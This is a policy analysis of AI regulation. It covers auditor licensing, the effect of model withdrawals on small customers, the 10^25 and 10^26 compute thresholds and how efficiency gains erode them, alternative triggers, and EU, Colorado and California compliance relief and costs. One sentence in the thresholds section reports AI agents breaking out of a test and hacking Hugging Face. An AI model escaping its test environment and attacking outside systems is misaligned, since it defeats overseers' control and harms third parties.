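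The Under Secretary must revoke an organisation's licence if models it verified turn out not to have acceptable safeguards, unless the organisation shows that it had identified the fault and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. Auditors usually have a reason to please the clients who pay them, but this rule also gives them a reason to report every weakness they can find. That should make their reports more candid, but also longer and harder to use.

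The bill defines acceptable safeguards as those that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An auditor would therefore have to weigh, for example, faster drug research against a small chance of a biological attack. An auditor's licence could depend on this calculation, but there is no agreed method for it, so the Institute for Security and Technology's complaint about missing methods applies here. The Under Secretary might have to choose between licensing nobody and licensing organisations with inadequate methods.

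New York may try something similar. In November 2026, StateScoop reported on a proposed second RAISE Act that would use auditors licensed by the state. The present act requires no audit, and Illinois requires one but does not license the auditor. Licensing would let New York remove a careless auditor without having to decide itself whether each model is safe. This would amount to a licence for models only if developers also had to wait for the auditor's approval before release. If the new act keeps the present thresholds for its heavier duties, no small developer would need to hire one of these auditors.

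A shortage of licensed auditors is likely to be a problem. If only three organisations held licences and each could assess four models a year, only twelve assessments would be available annually. If a rule required an assessment before release, the shortage would limit how many models could be released, even if officials refused none.

### What customers lose when a model is withdrawn

Small firms do not apply for these licences, but they depend on companies that would. If the six-person firm had built its hiring tool on Fable 5, the tool would have stopped working when Anthropic withdrew the model on 12 June, unless the firm had another model ready. If its customers pay a total of $40,000 a month and can claim refunds for lost days, the firm would owe about $25,000 for a 19-day interruption. If it took a week to test and switch to an older model, it would owe about $9,000, plus the cost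 of the work.

If the firm switches models, it has to repeat its tests for accuracy and discrimination, because the new model may rank the same candidates differently. Any fine-tuned version of a closed model normally stays on the supplier's servers and becomes unavailable when the original does. In the EU, once the rules for high-risk systems apply, a new underlying model could also count as a substantial modification and require another conformity assessment. The AI Act's definition excludes changes that the provider planned for in its first assessment, so the firm would do well to test a second model at the start and include it in the documents.

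The firm would also have little say in the decision. The government addresses its order to the developer, and a customer several steps down the supply chain may learn of it only when the service fails. The customer's contract determines whether it gets any money back, and suppliers commonly exclude liability for interruptions caused by government action. A small customer rarely has the bargaining power to change that clause, but it can look for a contract that promises notice and a refund of prepaid fees.

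The damage in June was probably modest, because Fable 5 had been available for only three days and few firms can have relied on it. The directive named only two models, so customers could return to older ones. Withdrawing a model that thousands of firms had used for a year would be much more disruptive, and emergency shutdown powers are designed for models already in use.

A limited release harms excluded firms differently, by giving their competitors a head start. When OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6, the six-person firm kept everything it already had, but a larger competitor on the list of vetted organisations could start improving its product at once. This advantage tends to go to companies that are already large, because a government that vets customers will find it easier to approve a bank or a defence contractor than a firm it has never heard of.

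Licensing could make customers more dependent on a few suppliers. If one of only three licence holders stops supplying its model, the other two may lack the capacity to take on everyone who needs to switch, or may raise their prices. The loss would be less disruptive with ten developers of comparable models. A firm can protect itself by keeping a copy of a model with downloadable parameters, which keeps running if its developer withdraws it, though an order could still make using it unlawful.

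A proper licence would be less disruptive for customers than what happened in June. A regulator that refuses permission before launch disappoints customers, but none of them has yet built a product on the model. Anthropic's customers had already had Fable 5 for three days when the government made its decision. A licensing law could also reduce the damage from later withdrawals, for example by giving existing customers time to move when the danger is not immediate.

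## How compute thresholds are chosen and how well they work

The two main compute thresholds, 10^25 and 10^26 operations, date from 2023, when OpenAI's GPT-4 was the leading model. They reasonably assume that more training generally makes a model more capable. But developers now get much more capability from each operation, and they also improve models in ways that the count leaves out.

### Where the numbers came from

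The first compute threshold to take effect was in President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* (Pistillo and colleagues, 2025). The order required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. No publicly known model had used that much, and outside estimates put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25, so the order was aimed at the next generation. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. *Beyond FLOPs*, by Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn of the law firm Cravath, points out that the government meant both figures to be temporary. President Trump revoked the order on taking office in 2025, but California, New York and Illinois have since adopted the general figure, without a lower one for biological models.

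The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, had no class of systemic-risk models. Legislators added it later and set the threshold at 10^25, which GPT-4 had probably already passed. The Commission explains that the capabilities of models above this level are "not yet well enough understood". That is a good reason to monitor the largest models, but it doesn't explain why monitoring should start at 10^25 rather than 3 × 10^25. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn complain that neither the EU nor the American regulators have given reasons for their numbers. The thresholds are round powers of ten, which suggests that nobody derived them from a level of danger.

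The US Treasury uses lower figures to regulate investment in Chinese AI companies. Since January 2025 it has prohibited certain investments in companies whose systems were trained with more than 10^25 operations, or 10^24 if the training data was mainly biological. Between 10^23 and those limits, investors only have to notify the Treasury. Notification is a small burden on investors, so the Treasury can set that threshold low even if some of the reported investments turn out not to matter.

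California's Senate Bill 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. A fine-tuned version would have counted as a new covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. At the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier, these amounts of compute cost about $140 million and $42 million, so the compute test would have decided nearly every case. But once computing became cheap enough that 10^26 operations cost less than $100 million, models just above the compute threshold would no longer have been covered. The State of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* also raises the dollar amounts with inflation every year, which would have exempted a few more models.

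Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that smaller, specialised models could be at least as dangerous as large ones, and that the focus on size risked "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement". A year later he signed S.B. 53, which uses the same 10^26 threshold. S.B. 53 mostly requires companies to publish and report information, so covering the wrong model does less damage, which helps reconcile the two decisions. It also exempts smaller companies from the heavier duties. A California Assembly committee added a $100 million revenue test to protect start-ups, and legislators later raised it to $500 million.

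### Fixed or moving, presumed or final

A developer can work out its legal position under a fixed compute threshold from its own records, but the threshold covers more models every year. Pistillo and colleagues cite research that the compute used for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024. At 4.5-fold growth, the first model would pass a threshold set ten times above the largest existing model in about 18 months.

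Legislators could instead cover the models nearest the frontier at the time, such as the ten largest, or all those trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest. This keeps the regulator's workload steady. However, to know whether the law applied to it, a developer would need to know how much compute its rivals used, which they usually keep secret. A model could also stop being covered because a competitor had trained a bigger one, even though it was no less dangerous than before.

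The AI Act combines a moving standard with a fixed one. It defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as those models improve. It also presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations has these capabilities, and that threshold does not rise automatically. Much of the argument over updating the EU threshold comes from this mismatch.

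Legislators also decide whether to allow exceptions to the threshold. In the EU, a provider can contest the presumption that applies above it, and the Commission can designate a model below it. The three American states allow neither exception to their 10^26 threshold. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn dislike compute as a measure but accept the need for a clear line, because a test with several qualitative criteria would leave developers unsure whether the law applied to them. South Korea's rule supports their point, since it adds two qualitative conditions to the compute figure and outsiders cannot tell whether any model meets all three. Still, the EU's approach lets a regulator correct mistakes in both directions.

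California bills have differed on who may change compute thresholds. S.B. 1047 would have let a state agency set new ones from 2027. An earlier version of S.B. 53 let the attorney general redefine which developers it covered, but the California Assembly replaced this with yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology to the legislature. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the department to aim for definitions that are simple, predictable and verifiable.

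Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* praises S.B. 53 but argues that its value depends on whether the state keeps updating its definition of "frontier". An agency could do that faster than a legislature, but a company about to spend $140 million on a training run has good reason to dislike a rule that an official can change halfway through. Bommasani and colleagues want governments to be able to replace the metric as well as change the threshold. The EU comes closest, since the Commission may amend the AI Act's compute threshold and supplement its benchmarks and indicators.

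### The case for counting compute

Pistillo and colleagues base their case on scaling laws, which describe how a model's errors in predicting text fall as developers increase its parameters, data and training compute. These errors fall smoothly, but practical abilities improve less evenly. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on arithmetic, then improved sharply when training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 operations.

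Some researchers think such jumps come from the scoring. If a test accepts only the exact answer to a sum, a model that gets more digits right each time seems to make no progress until it gets them all right. Pistillo and colleagues reply that success or failure is often what matters in practice, just as people judge a self-driving car by whether it crashes. Either way, a regulator can tell from a compute figure only that a larger model can probably do more than a smaller one of the same type and generation, not what either will be able to do.

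Compute also has practical advantages. A developer can calculate it before training, whereas a test of capabilities needs a model that is at least partly trained, which somebody could already have stolen or misused. An auditor with access to the records can recalculate it. And because 10^26 operations cost so much, the threshold leaves out universities, individual researchers and nearly all small companies without a separate exemption.

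In a 2024 paper, Heim and Koessler also recommend compute as a first filter to select models for closer examination. On this view, it doesn't matter much that compute is a rough guide to risk. If a harmless model is above the threshold, its developer has to do some tests and paperwork. Leaving out a dangerous model is a more serious mistake, because the authorities may then never examine it.

### What the count misses

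Computer scientist Sara Hooker argues that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable, and that a model trained with more compute is not always riskier. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) summarises this argument and develops the part about inference, the computing a model does when it answers a request.

A model's performance can improve after training ends, even though its training compute is fixed by then. A user can let the model reason for longer, have it attempt a problem many times and keep the best answer, or build it into an agent with memory and tools. None of the thresholds include the computing power this takes. For the 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier examples, 10,000 tokens of reasoning take about 1.4 × 10^15 operations. A thousand attempts of that length take 1.4 × 10^18, less than a four-millionth of the compute used to train the model. An operator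 can therefore use a thousand times more compute on a hard problem without changing the model's legal class.

Ansari suggests that an ability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers immediately might take only 10^24 in one that uses more compute at inference. These figures are illustrative, and the real ratio must vary a lot between tasks. Repeated attempts help most when software can check the result, as with computer code, and much less when nobody can tell a good attempt from a bad one.

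Adding inference to the count would not solve the problem, because the total would mostly reflect how much a model is used. If a service built on the same model processed ten trillion tokens a day, its inference would exceed the model's training compute in under five days. A threshold for that total would cover a busy customer service chatbot, while a thousand attempts to design a pathogen would add very little to it. How much a model improves when given more time matters more, and measuring that requires testing the model.

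Distillation can also keep a capable model below the thresholds, because the student's total excludes the compute used to train its teacher. Suppose a developer trains a teacher model with 200 billion active parameters, using 10^26 operations, and then uses it to generate 5 trillion tokens of text. Training a 70-billion-parameter student on that text takes 2.1 × 10^24 operations. Generating the text takes another 2 × 10^24, which the EU counts if the text is private. The student's total of 4.1 × 10^24 is well below the EU threshold and about 4% of the American one, although the student has acquired much of what the teacher can do.

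The usual reply is that the teacher model is above the threshold, so its developer is covered and the authorities have some warning of what copies will soon be able to do. Pistillo and colleagues argue more generally that if responsible developers reach new abilities first, others have time to prepare defences before those abilities spread. This reasoning is fair as long as the first model to reach a dangerous ability is a large one. It is less reassuring if anyone can download the student model for free and it lacks the teacher's safeguards.

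Compute thresholds also miss specialised models. A model that only designs proteins could be dangerous at 10^24 operations, which is why the 2023 order and the Treasury rule set lower thresholds for models trained on biological data. The large-model rules in the AI Act and the three state laws apply only to general-purpose models, so they don't cover a protein-design model however much compute it uses.

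Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn also expect thresholds to distort development, because companies might stop training just below them and release models more prone to errors and bias than necessary. This seems unlikely at 10^26, where a company with low revenue would avoid only light duties. It is more plausible at 10^25, because the EU's duties are heavier. But a developer can also improve its model by other means, such as more reasoning at inference, so the result may be a capable model that stays below the threshold rather than a bad one.

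Thresholds are also blamed for gaps that have other causes. When OpenAI agents broke out of a test and hacked the platform Hugging Face, California said the incident did not meet S.B. 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The obstacle was probably the law's narrow definition of a critical safety incident, which generally requires death or injury, so a lower compute threshold would not have helped.

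### What the models of 2026 show

CSIS cites Epoch AI estimates that three models were above 10^26 in May 2026 and about eighteen were above 10^25. Both thresholds limit the number of companies under supervision. The eighteen models come from fewer than eighteen developers, none of which is likely to be a small operator.

Anthropic's chief science officer published figures on 4 December 2026 that make it more doubtful whether the thresholds select the right models. Kaplan (2026) reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train. Kaplan adds that public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high. According to a clarification reported in a forum post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the figures include reinforcement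 learning and other later training, so they are comparable with the totals that the state laws count. According to a reply to the post, the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may still have used more than 10^26 operations.

This is a problem for the 10^26 threshold. Anthropic may well be a frontier developer because of its largest models, but the state laws require a transparency report only for models above the threshold. Anthropic could therefore have released several of the most capable models in the world without California law requiring a report on any of them. It may publish reports anyway, as large developers often do, but the law is meant to ensure that it does.

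The EU threshold fares better on this evidence, because a model can use considerably less than 10^26 operations and still exceed 10^25. In March 2025, Willison (2025), a programmer and blogger, relayed a statement from Anthropic that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10^26 model and had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train. At the chip speed and price assumed earlier, $30 million pays for about 2 × 10^25 operations, which is over the EU threshold but far below the American one. Anthropic also said that future models would be much bigger. They may be, but more than a year later most had still not reached 10^26.

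### How quickly a threshold erodes

Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in model capabilities to better algorithms. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. In other words, a developer needs about a sixth as much compute as it did the year before to train an equally capable model:

compute needed after *t* years = original compute ÷ 6^*t*

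Pistillo and colleagues cite an older, slower estimate that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling compute every nine months, or increasing it about 2.5-fold a year. The table shows how each rate would reduce the compute needed for a model that originally took 10^26 operations.

| Years later | Sixfold a year | Doubling every nine months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 4.0 × 10^25 |
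| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 6.3 × 10^24 |

At the faster rate, a model as capable as one trained with 10^26 operations could be trained with fewer than 10^25, the EU threshold, after about 15 months. At the slower rate, this would take two and a half years. With sixfold annual gains, the training cost would fall from about $140 million to $3.9 million after two years and $650,000 after three, even if chips get no cheaper. Few small operators would spend $650,000 on a training run, but many universities and start-ups could.

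The sixfold rate may not hold for small training runs. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new methods help large runs much more than small ones. In Davidson's invented example, a mixture of experts makes training 4 times as efficient at 10^25 operations but only 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20. Gains measured on the largest models may therefore overstate how much compute a university can save on a small run. This matters less for a company trying to match last year's best model just below the EU threshold, because a run of that size is still large enough to benefit.

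Erosion also makes it harder to catch a developer that lies about its total. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), who studied how to enforce proposed international AI agreements in *How to Catch a GPU*, expect detection of hidden facilities to fail first as the compute needed for a violation shrinks. Satellites can reliably find data centres above 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. At the speed assumed earlier, 10,000 of these chips need about 290 days to perform 10^26 operations, 29 days for 10^25 and eight days for 2.8 × 10^24. Training runs above 10^26 therefore mostly require facilities that are hard to hide, while runs above a much lower threshold could use facilities that satellites may miss. A developer can also make a run harder for outsiders to see by spreading it over several sites, which leaves the total unchanged.

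### Other triggers

Every trigger covers some systems it should not and misses others that it should cover.

| Trigger | Wrongly caught | Wrongly missed |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Large models that are outdated or inefficiently trained | Efficient, distilled and specialised models |
| Company revenue | Rich companies with unremarkable models | Well-funded laboratories with few sales |
| AI spending | Companies with large but harmless projects | Newcomers with cheaper methods |
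| Users | Popular, harmless apps | Powerful models with few users, or for internal use only |
| Capability tests | Models that do well in tests but not in practice | Models whose abilities the tests fail to bring out |
| Pretraining loss | Models that predict text well but can do little harm | Models that owe most of their ability to reinforcement learning |

Capability tests come closest to what legislators care about. They also keep working when models need less compute, because a model that can help build a weapon passes the test however little it used. But the tests have to be updated as models improve. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI models can complete, found that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, which was at the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks. In November 2026, METR's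 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities are getting harder to measure.

A test can show that a model exceeds a legal threshold even when it cannot show by how much, and the law needs only the former. Low scores are harder to interpret. A low score can mean that the model lacks the ability, that the testers did not try hard enough, or that the developer had a reason to want a low score. Tests also fit poorly with California's criterion that developers should know before training whether a threshold covers them.

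An index that combines many tests is harder to manipulate than a single test. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its own index rose almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two. The acceleration began at roughly the same time as the rise of reasoning models and the growing use of reinforcement learning. But a high overall score does not show whether a model is good at biology or only at mathematics, so a regulator would still need specific tests for the dangers that concern it.

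Pretraining loss is a newer candidate. It measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins, and lower is better. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories each adopt common limits based partly on loss, and cross a limit only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's figures. Better algorithms lower the loss, so they would not weaken a limit on loss as they weaken a limit on compute. Researchers can also forecast loss. But it does not capture anything that reinforcement learning adds, a large omission because developers increasingly rely on that stage. Companies would also have to measure loss on the same text, which none of their models had seen in training.

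Company size is much easier to establish, but it is a poor guide to any particular model. The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot initiative, lists six measures of size, including a valuation above $10 billion, more than $1 billion raised for AI development, more than $500 million a year in AI research spending, more than 500 employees in AI work, and training compute above 10^26. To be covered, a company must also have or control systems with frontier capabilities. A laboratory that has raised billions from investors but has few sales would meet the test for capital, though the $500 million revenue test would miss it.

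A law's error rates depend on how it combines its tests as well as on which tests it uses. Suppose two tests each miss 20% of dangerous models and wrongly catch 10% of harmless ones, and their errors are unrelated. A law that covers only models meeting both tests would wrongly catch 1% of harmless models but miss 36% of dangerous ones. If meeting either test were enough, the law would miss 4% of dangerous models but wrongly catch 19% of harmless ones. In practice the difference would be smaller, because companies that use a lot of compute usually also spend a lot of money, so the tests' errors overlap. California, New York and Illinois require both compute and revenue for their heavier duties and so accept more misses. The EU covers models that exceed its compute threshold or that the Commission designates, which suits a law that treats compute as a first filter.

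California may stop using size thresholds altogether. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) includes recommendations for state "baseline standards that all AI companies must follow" and for independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Taken literally, these standards would cover the six-person firm with the hiring tool. The state seems likely to exempt such firms or give them lighter standards, but it would then have to decide again where to draw the line.

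### Pressure to change the EU figure

Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026) that experts and EU governments had urged the European Commission to update the 10^25 threshold, and that tens of models were likely to pass it in the following months. The Commission had not committed to a change, and the figure was still 10^25 in early December.

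The argument for raising the threshold is that the class should contain the most advanced models, and 10^25 operations no longer singles them out. The AI Act supports this reading, because it lets the Commission amend the threshold to keep it in line with the state of the art. Efficiency gains are a reason to lower the threshold. With sixfold gains every year, 10^25 operations at the end of 2026 achieve what would have taken about 2 × 10^27 three years earlier. If a model with GPT-4's compute needed supervision in 2023, a model with the same compute needs it more now. Which argument is better depends on whether the class is for the leading models of the moment or for models above a certain level of danger. The Act's definition supports the first reading, while its concern with systemic risk supports the second.

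Raising the EU threshold to 10^26 would match the thresholds in the American states and South Korea, but it would cut the number of models covered from about eighteen to three, on Epoch AI's estimates for May. Kaplan's disclosure makes that increase hard to defend, because most of the year's Claude models would no longer be presumed to carry systemic risk, and the Commission would have to designate them one by one. A smaller increase, combined with capability benchmarks for models below the new threshold, would exempt some outdated models and still cover efficient ones.

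Raising the threshold could also lower the limit for some firms that fine-tune models. Firms that cannot estimate the original model's compute use the Commission's fallback limit, which is a hundred times lower for ordinary general-purpose models than for systemic-risk models. If the threshold rose to 10^26, a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would move from the systemic-risk class to the ordinary one. Firms that fine-tune it and rely on the fallback would then reach the limit with a hundredth of the compute, unless the Commission rewrote its guidelines at the same time.

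## What small firms are spared and what they still pay

The EU AI Act's high-risk rules will cover even a five-person firm that sells hiring software built on another company's model, because the software ranks job applicants. Changing the EU's compute threshold would not affect the firm, and the American frontier laws do not cover it either.

Legislators who base rules on use can ease the burden on small firms in three ways: exempt them entirely, give them a simpler procedure, or lower their maximum fine. An exemption saves a firm the most, but it leaves the people affected by the firm's system without the law's protection. A simpler procedure keeps that protection as long as the firm still does the underlying work. A lower maximum fine doesn't reduce the cost of complying, but it limits the penalty for a mistake. The EU mostly relies on simpler procedures and lower fines, while American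 states have tended to use exemptions. China's lighter local registration also helps many small developers, but it depends on whose model an app calls, not the developer's size.

### What the EU offers

The July 2026 amendment to the AI Act uses existing EU definitions of SMEs and small mid-caps, which set financial limits as well as staff limits of 250 and 750 respectively. An SME must have either annual turnover of up to €50 million or a balance sheet of up to €43 million, according to the Council of the European Union's *Omnibus IV* (2025), a negotiating note on similar changes to other laws. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the limits for small mid-caps as €150 million in turnover or a balance sheet of €129 million.

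A small firm may not qualify as an SME because of who owns it. The staff and turnover of a parent company count, so a large bank's ten-person subsidiary is not an SME. With some exceptions, a company is also not an SME if public bodies control a quarter or more of its votes, which can exclude a software company set up by a local council.

| Relief | SMEs | Small mid-caps |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified technical documentation | Yes | Yes |
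| Quality management in proportion to size | Yes | Yes |
| Simplified version of some parts of quality management | Yes, without partner or linked enterprises | No |
| Priority in national sandboxes | Yes | No |
| Priority in an EU-level sandbox | Yes | Yes |
| Lower of the two limits on fines for AI systems | Yes | Yes, except for prohibited practices |

The simplified documentation must still cover every element that the AI Act lists, but on a shorter form that the Commission must draw up. Notified bodies have to accept this form when they assess a system, which matters to makers of biometric systems and regulated products. The provider of a hiring tool carries out its own assessment, without a notified body.

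Quality management may be the more valuable relief. A quality management system is a set of written procedures for designing, testing, changing and monitoring a product. Providers may scale theirs to the size of their organisation if it remains rigorous enough to comply. The amended Act also lets SMEs meet some parts of the requirement in a simplified way, which the Commission must set out in guidelines. Until the recent amendment, only microenterprises, which have fewer than ten staff, could do this. A start-up loses the option if it has a partner enterprise, which broadly means another company with a stake of 25% or more, with an exception for venture capital investors.

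A regulatory sandbox lets a firm develop and test a system under an authority's supervision before release. Every EU country must have access to one by 2 August 2027. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo points out in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) that participants who follow the agreed plan in good faith avoid administrative fines but remain liable for any harm they cause. Raposo doubts that this protection is enough to attract many firms.

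The AI Office may also set up an EU-level sandbox, with priority for SMEs and small mid-caps. This priority is much less useful to small firms than it sounds, because the sandbox covers only systems that the AI Office supervises. A firm whose hiring tool runs on another company's model cannot normally use it, and neither can a maker of medical devices. ACT, a trade association for small developers whose sponsors include Apple, expects the wider opportunities for testing to help its members in health, finance and education.

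The AI Act caps fines at a fixed amount or a percentage of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for SMEs. The caps are €35 million or 7% for a prohibited practice, €15 million or 3% for most other breaches, and €7.5 million or 1% for misleading an authority. An SME with a turnover of €1.5 million therefore faces maximum fines of €105,000, €45,000 and €15,000.

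Small mid-caps get the lower maximum fine only for the last two kinds of breach. A small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million could pay up to €3 million for breaking the high-risk rules, but up to €35 million for a prohibited practice. Neither class gets a lower maximum on fines for providers of general-purpose models.

### What stays the same

Even the smallest provider of a high-risk system has to manage risks, check its data, design the system so people can oversee it, and test its accuracy. It must also register the system and tell users when they are dealing with AI. ACT complains that the amendment gave no relief from the rules for general-purpose models either, although those rules cover few small firms.

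Most of the relief for small firms is for providers. A five-person recruitment agency that only uses a hiring tool doesn't need technical documentation or a quality management system, so simplifying those requirements doesn't help it. It must still follow the tool's instructions, have a competent person oversee the tool, keep its logs and inform applicants of its use. The agency's main relief is the lower limit on fines.

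An authority can also order a provider to withdraw a system from the market. This is more serious for a firm with a single product, which might have to close, than for a large company with many. Authorities must consider the economic viability of smaller companies when they impose penalties, but they can hardly leave a dangerous system on sale to keep its maker in business.

### Colorado's lost exemption

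Colorado's 2024 AI law contained the best-known American exemption based on headcount. It would have excused deployers with fewer than 50 full-time-equivalent employees from running a risk management programme, carrying out impact assessments and publishing a statement about their systems. To qualify, they would have had to use the system as its developer intended and not train it on their own data. They would still have had to notify the people affected.

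The law never took effect. The Colorado General Assembly replaced it in 2026 with *Senate Bill 26-189*, which exempts nobody based on headcount or revenue. The new law defines a deployer as any "person doing business in Colorado" that uses a covered system. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, notes that it also applies to nonprofits.

Small firms lost less than this suggests, because the new law also dropped the risk programmes and impact assessments from which they would have been exempt. From 1 January 2027, a deployer whose system materially influences a decision on matters such as jobs, housing, loans or health care has to:

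- tell people beforehand that it uses such a system, for which a prominent public notice is enough
- explain the decision and the system's role within 30 days if the outcome is adverse
- let people correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, have a person reconsider the decision
- keep records for three years

Suppose a five-person firm uses a ranking tool on 200 applicants and rejects 190. It must provide 190 explanations, which it can largely automate. If one in twenty rejected applicants asks for a human review and each review takes half an hour, the reviews take about five hours in total. The words "commercially reasonable" also give the firm some flexibility that a large employer would find harder to claim.

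A firm that builds a tool only for its own use is not a developer under Colorado's law, whereas in the EU it can be both provider and deployer. Until 2030, Colorado's attorney general must normally give firms 60 days to correct a violation before suing, unless they broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The legislature budgeted for only 0.4 of a full-time post to implement the law, so the state is unlikely to inspect many small firms.

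Businesses still object to the timetable. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) complains that the final rules will appear shortly before the start date and that the state has published no quantitative analysis of their cost. The attorney general has promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw points out that this promise is not binding. The Chamber wants a year's delay after the rules are final.

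California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day but include an exemption that doesn't depend on headcount. Zweifel-Keegan explains that a company is exempt if it meets all three of these conditions: it has less than about $28 million in annual revenue, handles the personal information of fewer than 100,000 consumers or households a year, and earns no more than half its revenue from selling or sharing personal information. The rules could therefore cover a three-person data broker but not a manufacturer with 100 staff.

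Headcount exemptions are now found mainly in older discrimination laws, which also apply when an employer uses AI. The main federal statute covers employers with at least 15 employees, California's covers those with at least five, and Illinois's generally covers those with at least one. California's civil rights regulators have issued rules on automated hiring under the state's statute. A four-person firm may therefore be exempt from those rules but subject to Colorado's if it also recruits there.

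### What compliance costs

Nearly all the cost figures in the European debate come from one study, which the Commission paid for and the Brussels think tank CEPS carried out with two consultancies. *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021) estimated costs from the time each new task would take.

CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) restates the estimate that the technical requirements would add 17% to the cost of an AI system for a company that met none of them already. A new quality management system would cost between €193,000 and €330,000 to set up, plus €71,400 a year to maintain. The study assumed that 10% of AI systems would be high-risk.

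The memorandum published with the Commission's proposal in 2021 gave much lower figures. It put the cost of compliance at €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. A user would spend another €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight. These estimates excluded quality management. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff explained that most companies making AI systems already had a quality management system and that including it would be "misleading".

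That assumption is reasonable for a medical device maker, because safety law already requires it to manage quality. It is much weaker for hiring or exam software, which no product safety law covers. A small firm in those fields may well have no formal quality system, and the Commission's figures would then leave out its largest expense.

Critics overestimated the cost. Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* said a typical small or medium-sized enterprise would pay up to €400,000 to deploy a high-risk system. Mueller wrote it for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank affiliated with ITIF, whose funders include large technology companies. CEPS replied that the €31 billion estimate apparently came from applying the 17% to all AI investment, when only about a tenth of systems would be high-risk. Correcting for that alone reduces the estimate to about €3 billion.

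The €400,000 figure is probably the highest set-up cost plus one year's maintenance. Tech Monitor quotes a rebuttal that such a bill would be a "truly exceptional case". The figure is a fair estimate of the most that a provider with no quality system would pay in its first year, but it is wrong for a firm that only deploys an AI system, since deployers do not need a quality system.

Voss (2022), a paper by the German MEP Axel Voss, estimated that the same €400,000 cost would cut an average SME's profits by 40%, assuming a turnover of €10 million and a profit margin of 10%. But most EU companies are micro or small enterprises, and €10 million is the upper turnover limit for a small enterprise. The estimate therefore understates the burden on the smallest firms. At the same margin, a firm with a turnover of €1 million would need four years' profit to cover the cost.

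Surveys of small firms add little. DIGITALEUROPE, which represents the technology industry, based *Sandboxing the AI Act* (2023) on interviews in eight European countries, mostly with chief executives, and warns that its figures are not representative. In a 2022 survey by the German initiative appliedAI and several start-up associations, about a third of 113 AI start-ups expected to have a high-risk system, compared with the study's 10%. They were judging themselves against a draft of the law, and firms that expect trouble from a law are more likely to answer a survey about it. Still, a high share would not be surprising, because start-ups often sell to employers, schools and hospitals.

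All these figures are forecasts based on drafts of the Act. Nobody can measure the actual cost of the high-risk rules until firms must comply with them, from December 2027.

### A budget for ten people

The table covers a hypothetical firm with ten staff, a turnover of €1.5 million and a profit of €150,000. The firm spent €170,000 developing a hiring tool, its only high-risk system, and will assess the tool itself. The table uses the 2021 prices. The first column uses the lowest estimate for a new quality system. The second applies if the firm already has a quality system, and uses the upper end of the Commission's estimates.

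| | Starting from nothing | Quality system already in place |
|---|---|---|
| Technical requirements | €28,900 | €7,000 |
| Setting up quality management | €193,000 | €0 |
| Verifying compliance | Included above | €7,500 |
| Maintaining quality management for four more years | €285,600 | No extra cost assumed |
| Total over five years | €507,500 | €14,500 |
| Average per year | €101,500 | €2,900 |
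| Share of annual profit | 68% | 2% |

Most real firms will fall somewhere between the two columns. A careful developer already tests its software and records changes, even if it doesn't call this quality management. The budget leaves out legal advice and the cost of retesting the tool if the supplier withdraws the underlying model.

Quality management accounts for 94% of the costs in the first column, so the new relief is worth most there. If the simplified rules halved that cost, the firm would save about €239,000 over five years and its annual bill would fall to 36% of profit. The simplified documentation form is worth far less. It would save the firm roughly €2,900 if it halved the work and if documentation costs about the same as each of the other four technical requirements the study priced. How much the amendment helps small providers therefore depends largely on the Commission's guidelines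 on quality management.

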